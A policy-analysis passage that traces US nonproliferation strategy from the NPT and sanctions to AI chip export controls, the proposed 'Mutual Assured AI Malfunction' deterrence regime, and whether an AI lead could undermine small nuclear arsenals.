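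Gavin gives two motives for inhibition, protection from nuclear attack and freedom of action. His main evidence that it was a separate aim from containing the Soviet Union is that Washington applied it to friends as well as enemies. If Washington had cared only about containment, it might have welcomed a West German bomb. He makes the same argument about Iran, where he thinks neither the Iranian government's ideology nor a wish to provide global security is the main reason for American pressure. There is some support for this from the 1970s, when Washington pressed the Shah, then a close ally, to accept limits on making plutonium.

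Several reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a discussion of Gavin's article and three related ones, thought he exaggerated how consistent the policy was. Pakistan is the best counterexample. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being", because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The historian Leopoldo Nuti concluded that containment took priority over nonproliferation whenever the two seriously conflicted.

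The end of the Cold War removed most of that conflict. *A subtle call to greatness*, by Campbell Craig, Jan Ruzicka and Kjølv Egeland, counts how often the US government's published security strategies mentioned the spread of nuclear and similar weapons. The Reagan administration's January 1987 strategy mentioned it three times in 41 pages, and the Bush administration's August 1991 strategy mentioned it 31 times in 34 pages. The measure is crude, but the increase fits Monteiro's claim that a dominant state with no equal rival has more to lose from a weak opponent's bomb.

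### The treaty as superpower collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the work of a cartel. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union had learned from France and China that a new nuclear power could disrupt their alliances. Neither wanted to restrain its allies while the other took advantage, so they cooperated.

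The superpowers lacked the resources to coerce every country that might want a bomb, so they offered most states a bargain attractive enough for them to comply voluntarily, and coerced the few that refused. Suppose they had the resources to coerce five states, and 40 were able to build a bomb. If the bargain satisfied 36, the superpowers could coerce the other four, but if it satisfied only 20, the system would fail. The coercion also made the bargain more attractive, because a government that gave up the bomb could expect the superpowers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

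To test this, Coe and Vaynman examined the treaty's negotiation and compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Nuti thinks they overlook the wider Cold War, and he gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb. He also argues that the superpowers accepted the existing order only after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and each could destroy the other.

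Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks recent research has done much to undermine the view of the treaty as a "grand bargain" between states with the bomb and states without it. Coe and Vaynman's theory is more compatible with that view, because their cartel works only if most states find the bargain worth keeping. *Durable institution under fire* lists similar superpower motives, including keeping their military advantages and avoiding being dragged into other countries' nuclear wars. Small states shared this last interest, since they would suffer in such a war too.

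### How Washington made the treaty permanent

In the 1960s the superpowers wanted a permanent nonproliferation treaty. Italy, Switzerland and others refused to bind themselves forever without progress on disarmament, so the treaty ran for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage. At the 1995 conference Indonesia proposed extending the treaty in 25-year periods and Venezuela proposed only five more years, while Mexico and Egypt also opposed a permanent extension. The United States still got a permanent extension without binding conditions.

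*A subtle call to greatness* attributes this to American dominance and describes how Washington used it:

- It had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomats. Extension needed a majority of all members, so an absent state was as good as a vote against. In 1990 only 84 of 140 members had attended a review, and with that turnout a majority would have meant 71 votes, or about 85 percent of those present. In 1995, 174 states came, and the US Department of Energy paid for Palau's representative to fly in.
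- It dealt one by one with members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that had avoided joining either Cold War bloc.
- It reminded Mexico of a recent American rescue of the Mexican economy, and President Clinton sent tough messages to Mexico and Egypt. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government dropped its opposition.
- It argued that the treaty would continue even if the conference failed, so states that held out would anger Washington for nothing.

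In return, the other members got a stronger review process, a statement of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these gave them a way to force disarmament. Negotiators finished a nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and talks on a promised ban on producing material for nuclear weapons have not begun.

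Other scholars see the outcome as a real compromise, or credit a wide network of American allies and partners. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the idea of a massive power play "simplistic", though he had worked for the winning side. There is good evidence of pressure, but it does not show how many states would have agreed without it. South Africa wanted the treaty to last because it had just given up its own bombs, although it also needed American investment. Italy had come to worry more about terrorists and new nuclear states than about the superpowers' arms race. States could also accept a 27-year-old treaty that had mostly worked more easily than an untried one.

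The states that joined the treaty in this period strengthen the case that dominance mattered. Fifty-one joined in the 1990s, compared with 28 from 1980 to 1989. Some were new countries, but they also included China, France, Argentina and Brazil, which had long objected to the treaty. Julio Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, attributed his country's decision to join partly to the emergence of "only one dominant power" and to strong American pressure.

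The members without nuclear weapons gave up their threat to let the treaty lapse when they agreed to make it permanent. The 2015 review conference failed over the Middle East proposal, and Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. The May 2026 conference also failed, but the treaty stayed in force. Some frustrated members have turned to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

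The great powers may also be losing interest in enforcement. A Quincy Institute brief from January 2026 warns that their rivalry is eroding the cooperation the regime depends on. *A subtle call to greatness* adds that the frozen nuclear order hurts Washington in the long term. A rising China, protected by its own nuclear deterrent, can catch up economically and militarily without fearing the preventive war that a dominant power might once have started.

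### Sanctions work best as a threat

American sanctions have a poor record of stopping existing nuclear programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that their main effect is to deter governments from starting programmes, which this record doesn't show. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or protection then had good reason not to start a programme. Those that started one anyway had less to lose, so sanctions seldom stopped them.

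Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters all 16. The other four start programmes, the United States punishes them, and only one gives up. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 25 percent, even though the policy stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Miller also found that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. The timing fits the sanctions laws, but it also fits Gheorghe's argument that suppliers of nuclear technology began to act together in the mid-1970s. Most advanced countries had also joined the treaty by then. Miller's finding about dependence helps to separate these explanations, because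 supplier controls alone would not obviously affect America's friends most. But America's friends also tend to have its protection, which reduces their need for a bomb.

If Miller is right, sanctions are much better at restraining states that depend on the dominant state than states that oppose it. The recalcitrant states in Monteiro's theory would then be the hardest to influence without war. Whenever Washington cut an opponent off from trade, it would also make that opponent less afraid of future sanctions. Miller (2019) called for steps to keep sanctions a viable tool against proliferation.

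Sanctions and other pressure may work better if the target can save face. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government caught pursuing a bomb is more likely to stop if it can deny that it ever broke the rules. Because nuclear technology also has civilian uses, a government can often make this denial. Iran could accept strict limits in 2015 while insisting that its programme had always been peaceful. The same ambiguity also makes cheating easier to hide.

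### What weak states gain

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) gives the main argument that nonproliferation serves everyone. As more states join the treaty, each can be more confident that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and so feels safer without one.

Two rival neighbours might both prefer neither having the bomb to both having it, yet each would build one if it thought the other was doing so. Without inspections, a race that neither wanted might start if each saw, say, a 30 percent chance that the other was building a bomb. Inspections that lowered that estimate to 5 percent could prevent the race, and poor countries would benefit most because they could least afford it.

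Latin America provides good evidence that weak states wanted nonproliferation for themselves. Mexico led negotiations for a regional ban on nuclear weapons, signed in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico was later among the states that resisted making the global treaty permanent. It objected to the privileges of the nuclear powers but still wanted its neighbours to remain without nuclear weapons.

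The treaty is a less equal exchange for a state whose main enemy is the dominant power. Iran gains if Saudi Arabia has no bomb, but the treaty leaves American weapons in place and forbids Iran the one weapon that might deter an American invasion. The exchange is much better for most members, whose most likely enemies are neighbours without the bomb. Nonproliferation can therefore serve American dominance and still benefit most weak states.

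### Guarantees to allies

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a security guarantee reduces *B*, the security an ally would gain from its own bomb. The threat to withdraw the guarantee also raises *C*, what the ally would lose by building one.

The United States used the second effect on South Korea. In 1971 it withdrew about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay and began a weapons programme. He gave it up later in the decade after Washington threatened to reconsider the whole relationship. Hal Brands, who reviewed Gavin's article, asked how much of an ally's restraint comes from the guarantee itself and how much from the American troops who back it up. Park's decision suggests that the troops mattered a great deal, because the defence treaty had not changed when he started the programme.

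The threat to abandon an ally works only if the ally relies on American protection, but each use makes that protection look less reliable. North Korea's long-range missiles add to the problem because defending South Korea could now lead to the destruction of an American city. The worry, as Global Security Review describes it, is whether Washington would trade Los Angeles for Seoul.

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, doubts about American protection led several allied governments to discuss nuclear weapons more openly.

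| State | Developments in 2025 and early 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | In November 2025 it obtained American support for steps towards enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civilian use. President Lee Jae-myung opposes building a bomb. |
| Japan | In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government restated its policy against them. |
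| Germany | In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. |
| Poland | In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons. In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki spoke in favour of developing a nuclear capability. |
| Saudi Arabia | In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. |

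None of these developments amounted to a decision to build a bomb. Germany and Saudi Arabia were looking for another protector, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered European allies a larger role in French nuclear deterrence. South Korea was interested in enrichment, which would shorten the time it needed to build a bomb. Narang calls this insurance hedging. Governments can also talk about building a bomb to get a firmer promise from Washington.

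These allies are harder to stop than Iran or Libya. Japan has plenty of plutonium, South Korea builds its own reactors and missiles, and the United States is very unlikely to bomb either. The best way for the United States to restrain them is to protect them, but they have begun to doubt that protection. If these allies built nuclear weapons, opponents of the United States could also argue more easily that the rules apply only to its opponents.

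### Chips as the new enriched uranium

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. That aim was openly competitive, whereas American officials had presented the permanent extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a gift to future generations.

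*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the nuclear comparison explicit. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", which they define as terrorist groups and small pariah states.

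| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Detection | Inspectors measure declared material, but a hidden plant can be small | Big data centres are conspicuous, but smuggled chips and copied models are not |
| Benefit for restraint | Civilian technology, restraint by neighbours, and a promise of disarmament | Access to American chips |
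| Enforcement | Inspections, UN and American sanctions, sometimes attacks | Mainly American export licences and prosecutions |
| Shared rules | A nearly universal treaty | None |

Chips are suited to export controls for some of the same reasons uranium is. They are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used on a model and its performance on standard tests.

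One successful theft of weapons-grade uranium could give a state its first bomb, whereas 1,000 smuggled chips are only 1 percent of a 100,000-chip data centre and can't train the same model in the same time. But better software keeps reducing the computing power that a given AI capability requires, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly constant. If that computing requirement fell by two-thirds every year, 1,000 chips could do after three years what had taken 27,000.

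An enrichment plant that makes enough uranium for a bomb a year can be hard to detect, because it can fit in a modest building and draw little electricity. A leading AI data centre is easier to detect, because it can use as much power as a city and satellites can see it being built. Small shipments of chips are much harder to track. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

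Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence for each chip sale and a notification whenever chips move. They would use inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips stay put. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and stop working in a forbidden country. No one can build such a feature into uranium. They accept that these features would be imperfect and recommend them only to supplement export controls.

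In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips freely, most countries faced limits, and opponents such as China, Iran and North Korea could buy none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May and made separate deals with governments such as those of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Buyers under these arrangements promise to guard the chips and not to pass them on. They do not give up a class of weapon, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do, and the United States does not promise to limit its own AI in return. Pariah states get no offer, whereas even Iran could claim a right to civilian nuclear energy.

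American export controls cover many chips made abroad, because making them depends on American technology. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. In Miller's account of sanctions, threats similarly work because the target depends on the United States. But China has responded by spending heavily on making its own chips, and if it succeeds, the controls will become much less effective.

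Commercial interests also work against the controls. A US rule of January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading model. The earlier policy had been to refuse such sales. Supporters of the sales argued that refusing them would only help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Gheorghe blames this kind of competition among suppliers for the early spread of nuclear technology.

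### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike a state that gives away uranium, a developer that releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, still has the model, and so does everyone who downloads it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a release irreversible. They want an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, because terrorists could use them to make biological weapons.

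By 2025 the best openly released models trailed the best closed ones by months. Chip controls can still make it harder to train a new model or run millions of copies. But a weak state that can download a fairly recent model needs far fewer chips to use it than its developer needed to train it. The controls therefore do more to keep such a state from matching the leader than to keep it from using AI at all.

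AI also has far greater civilian value than nuclear technology. A country without reactors can buy its electricity elsewhere, but if AI comes to do much of the work in an economy, a country without it will fall behind in almost everything. Nuclear rules can separate most civilian uses from military ones by enrichment level, because power-reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb. No similar threshold separates the uses of AI, since a model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also contain much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

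Governments also disagree about what they want to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China and the United States share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and that China might track its chips if the United States tracked its own. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests such cooperation is possible if both powers come to fear the spread of AI more than they value its use against each other. But a country that is behind can gain by giving its models away, which wins users abroad and weakens the leader's advantage. Chinese companies have released many of the best open models. If Nuti is right that the nuclear superpowers cooperated only after reaching parity, an AI agreement may also have to wait until neither side hopes to win outright.

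### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that great powers deal with rivalry through sabotage instead of export controls. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might use it to dominate all others, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore have reason to disable any project to build it before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

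They describe a series of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies learn what a rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyber attacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI superpowers already deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the stand-off stable, the paper recommends that states make their red lines clear, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish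 dangerous projects from ordinary services.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, objected in 2025 that MAIM lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody knows when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Progress may also come from a research idea that satellites can't see. So a rival could attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

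Another weakness of the comparison with mutual destruction is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first to stop another from gaining power. That makes MAIM closer to preventive war. It is also harder to carry out, because one surviving warhead can be enough for retaliation, but erasing a finished model requires finding every copy. If there are copies at ten sites and each attack has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Sabotage looks more promising during training, which needs a large data centre, though the developer could resume elsewhere from a saved copy.

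In the earlier model, a preventive attack is worthwhile if *p* × *L* > *W*. A state that expects to be dominated has an enormous *L*, so even a modest chance *p* that the rival will succeed could justify action. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, which makes *W* enormous too. Secret sabotage is much less risky, so one would expect far more hacking than bombing. It is doubtful that hacking would be enough, since Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's enrichment programme by only some months.

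Weak states would play little part in this stand-off. Few have intelligence services that could repeatedly disable a superpower's AI projects, and none could bomb a superpower's data centres without risking their own destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrain great powers through mutual threats but to deny small pariah states the technology itself. Those states could not block a dominant AI as the great powers could, and they would not receive civilian benefits like those the nuclear treaty offers its members. This could make other deterrents, including nuclear weapons, more attractive to them.

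## Whether an AI lead would make small deterrents fail

A weak state shut out of advanced AI might fall back on nuclear weapons, but they would protect it only if a country with a long lead in AI could not disarm it. A small arsenal relies on four things:

- concealment, so that an attacker can't find every weapon;
- numbers, so that some weapons survive even if the attacker finds most of them;
- a working command system, so that the order to fire gets through;
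- penetration, so that the weapons get past the enemy's defences.

AI could help an attacker overcome each of these, but the larger claims about it are forecasts.

| The arsenal relies on | What an attacker can already do | What some analysts forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment on land | Take radar images at night and through cloud, and sort them with software | Track every launcher almost continuously |
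| Concealment at sea | Trail some noisy submarines | Follow every submarine with satellites and undersea drones |
| Numbers | Aim several accurate weapons at each known site | Build weapons faster and more cheaply than the owner can add targets |
| Command | Use AI to find flaws in ordinary software | Delay or block a launch order |
| Penetration | Try to stop a few long-range missiles | Stop large numbers of them cheaply |

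### Finding the weapons

Satellites with cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar satellites work at any hour and in any weather, but they used to be expensive. Based on figures from a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study, watching an area three-quarters of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each.

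A small commercial radar satellite now costs $5 million to $10 million. It covers only about a hundredth as much ground as earlier, more expensive satellites, so the cost of watching all of Russia or China has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The smaller coverage matters less over North Korea, which is about one-eightieth the size of China.

AI helps an attacker find launchers mainly by sorting images. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes a podcast on global risks, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence but accepted that it is well suited to spotting launchers. The United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and software could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

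A US military research programme uses machine learning to look for signs that North Korea and others are preparing to launch missiles. Fetter and Sankaran also describe an Air Force experiment, reported in 2021, in which a program trained to recognise a missile from one angle was tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Image recognition has improved since then, but an attacker would still have to know how far to trust it in wartime conditions it had not been trained on.

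Even accurate software can produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 launchers share the roads with 100,000 other large vehicles, and the software recognises 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. It would flag about 1,050 vehicles, of which about 50 would be launchers. In a poor country with the same number of launchers but 5,000 other large vehicles, it would flag about 100, and half would be launchers. Light traffic therefore makes a small state's launchers easier to pick out.

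A state can make its missile launchers harder to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary lorry. Dummy launchers and netting over roads are cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran add that Russia or China could help North Korea or Iran find ways to fool American recognition software.

Analysts disagree more sharply about submarines. In the June 2026 article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines, lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and undersea drones to follow them. Fetter and Sankaran think radar could detect a wake only if the searcher already knew roughly where to look. By their account, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres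 leaves no detectable wake.

Their objection seems decisive against radar alone, but not against a large fleet of drones. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a state can also use the same sensors and vehicles to protect its submarines from whatever is hunting them. All this matters much less to a state like North Korea, which keeps most of its nuclear weapons on land.

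### Disrupting command

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where better targeting would not help an attacker, but the networks that carry orders may have flaws. Pimpale notes that Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, has shown that AI can find such flaws in software. He thinks an attacker could use them to confuse or slow an early-warning system, though probably not to take it over. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to get into a nuclear command network.

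An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. It would have to practise on a copy, built from incomplete knowledge of a very secret system. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that American nuclear weapons are not connected to a network, and that bombs and missiles can run on technology from the 1950s. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

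A poor state is more exposed in some ways. It has fewer backup links and no early-warning satellites, so it has little chance of launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any land. Pimpale says a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. But buried telephone lines, couriers and orders written in advance give a hacker little to attack. If only one person can order a launch, an attacker may not need to hack anything because it could kill that person, as the killing of Khamenei in an air campaign suggests.

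### The cost-exchange ratio

Missile defence has usually cost the defender more than the attacker. Strategists measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only ten cents for each of the attacker's dollars.

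The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. At that rate, a defender needs six interceptors for a 99 percent chance of stopping one missile, if their failures are independent. Decoys increase that number. The table shows what it would cost to stop a single $1 million missile.

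| | At $10 million per interceptor | At $100,000 per interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor, which always works | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Six interceptors | $60 million | $600,000 |
| Six for the missile and six for each of nine convincing decoys | $600 million | $6 million |

If decoys are cheap and convincing, the defender spends more than the attacker even when each interceptor costs only $100,000. The outcome depends on whether AI can tell decoys from warheads. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help, but its developers would need good data on enemy decoys, and the enemy could hide that data or stage misleading missile tests.

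Cutting the price from $10 million to $100,000 is also a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale's article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would leave the interceptor and the missile costing the same. His longer study refers to "orders of magnitude".

His evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration, which are mostly mental work, make up about half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to remove most of the cost of parts, assembly and launch operations. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them, and that military products carry extra paperwork and security costs. Even so, a tenfold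 fall looks optimistic without better robots, and a hundredfold fall much more so.

The ratio matters less when one side is far richer. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have an economy 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, so they could afford to spend far more on each interceptor than North Korea spends on each missile. He also says the United States is considering a defence that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's. If AI cut that cost tenfold, Washington could easily pay the resulting bill of about $17.5 billion a year.

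With today's 44 interceptors, the United States could fire four at each of ten North Korean missiles. If each interceptor had an independent 55 percent chance of hitting its target, the chance that at least one missile got through would still be about 34 percent. A few hundred more interceptors would greatly lower that risk, unless North Korea added missiles or decoys. Britain and France faced a similar problem in the Cold War. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), they built only enough weapons to get through Moscow's missile defences and did not try to match the Soviet arsenal.

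A shield over the United States would not cover Seoul or Tokyo, which North Korea can reach within minutes with shorter-range missiles. A state could also try to deliver a bomb by ship or undersea drone, or smuggle it into a port. These methods are slow and uncertain, but anyone planning to attack that state would have to account for them.

### How much dominance an AI lead could bring

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its opponents without disrupting nuclear deterrence. One example is a cyber weapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. It might come from sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, or from a missile defence that stops all retaliation.

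An AI lead far too small to disarm a large nuclear power could still disarm a small one. A defence that can stop 20 missiles hardly affects Russia's deterrent, but it might remove most of North Korea's ability to strike the United States.

Dominance below the nuclear level would hurt weak states even if their nuclear weapons still worked. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with a large lead in AGI could win proxy wars because its nuclear-armed opponents could not credibly threaten nuclear retaliation over such limited stakes. A small arsenal might deter an invasion of its owner's territory but do nothing to protect its owner's allies.

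Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a strategic monopoly, and that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a large enough AI lead. The easiest way would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons sit in known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea, hit everything else within minutes, and intercept whatever was left. Accurate weapons with small warheads might keep deaths in the tens of thousands.

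Winter-Levy and Lalwani answer that such an attack would have to work almost perfectly against every type of weapon at once, and that nobody could rehearse it. Even if an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese weapon, a president would have good reason to doubt it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. They also point out that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

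They make an exception for very fast progress, within months, which might give an attacker a usable advantage before others could adapt. The attacker's opponents might not know that they had become vulnerable, because they can see new satellites and interceptors but not better analysis of data the attacker already collects.

### Near-perfection against fifty weapons

This debate is mostly about Russia and China. Pimpale largely leaves out North Korea, Pakistan and other smaller nuclear powers, and says only that the tactics against them would be much the same. But the odds of success would be very different. The table shows the chance of stopping an entire arsenal, on the ground or in flight, if the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each weapon.

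| Chance of stopping each weapon | Chance of stopping all 600 | Chance of stopping all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost zero | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 55% | 95% |

An arsenal of 600 weapons is close to the size of China's. An attacker could stop 99.9 percent of an arsenal by destroying 99 percent of the weapons on the ground and intercepting 90 percent of the rest. At that rate it would usually stop all of 50 weapons, but at least one of 600 would get through almost half the time. The attacker's search would also be easier against a state with no submarines at sea, since those are the hardest to find.

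A 95 percent chance of success may still not be good enough, because it leaves a 5 percent risk of losing a city if the arsenal's owner is sure to retaliate. In an earlier example, a 2 percent risk was enough to deter an invasion. Some strategists, who favour "damage limitation", would reply that losing one city is very different from losing twenty. An American president who already expected a nuclear attack might agree, but one deciding whether to start a war would probably find even one city too many.

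The table also leaves out mistakes that affect every weapon at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the owner has a tunnel network or a type of decoy that the attacker doesn't know about. The chance of complete success then cannot be much above 90 percent, however good the attacker's sensors are. AI is therefore more likely to make a small arsenal unreliable than useless. The owner would be in most danger if the dominant state became overconfident and attacked, because the owner might still retaliate but deterrence would already have failed.

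### The owner's replies and their accident risks

A state that fears a first strike can make its weapons harder to find or easier to fire. Decoys are probably the safest option, because a dummy launcher cannot start a war. Dispersing real launchers and driving them faster makes road accidents more likely, and crews that stay off the radio to avoid detection are harder to call back. Letting crews fire on their own authority carries the dangers described earlier.

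A state could also automate its retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might adopt such systems, perhaps ones that fire unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter, a global cooling that would ruin harvests, by exploding a hidden stockpile in place. That would take a very large stockpile. Fifty weapons exploded at a remote site would be unlikely to do it, because the predicted cooling comes mainly from the smoke of burning cities.

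Suppose a state faces a 0.5 percent chance each year of a disarming attack, and an automatic launch system would halve that chance but has a 1 percent chance each year of firing by mistake. The system would lower the yearly risk of attack by 0.25 percentage points while adding a 1 percent risk of accidental launch. The state might still choose it if it thought an attack was much more likely than 0.5 percent, or if its leaders cared more about deterring their enemies than about avoiding accidents.

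Computers have already added to fears of a first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American attack. The paper links biased assessments to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Better AI could make early warning more accurate, but a weak state would probably have less data to train it on and less time to check its output.

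Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident they could retaliate to be more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, an AI lead would make states with small arsenals take the greatest risks. Several governments have given assurances that people will keep control of nuclear launches, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that these assurances remove the danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that states have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it.

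These reactions could begin long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and shorten the time they allow for decisions even if they only fear such a strike. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count nuclear instability among the risks of an AI race and doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers.

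### Biological, chemical and cyber weapons

If nuclear weapons became less reliable, weak states might look for a substitute in other weapons that AI could make easier to develop. The best direct evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups in the trial could use the internet, but only one could also use AI chatbots.

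About four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis of the pooled results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore rule out a very large benefit on these tasks but are compatible with a useful benefit or none.

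The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. It is also weak evidence about what governments could do with AI. A state can hire trained biologists, who might gain more from AI than beginners because they can spot its errors and carry out its suggestions. And the participants did not have to mass-produce a pathogen, keep it stable or spread it.

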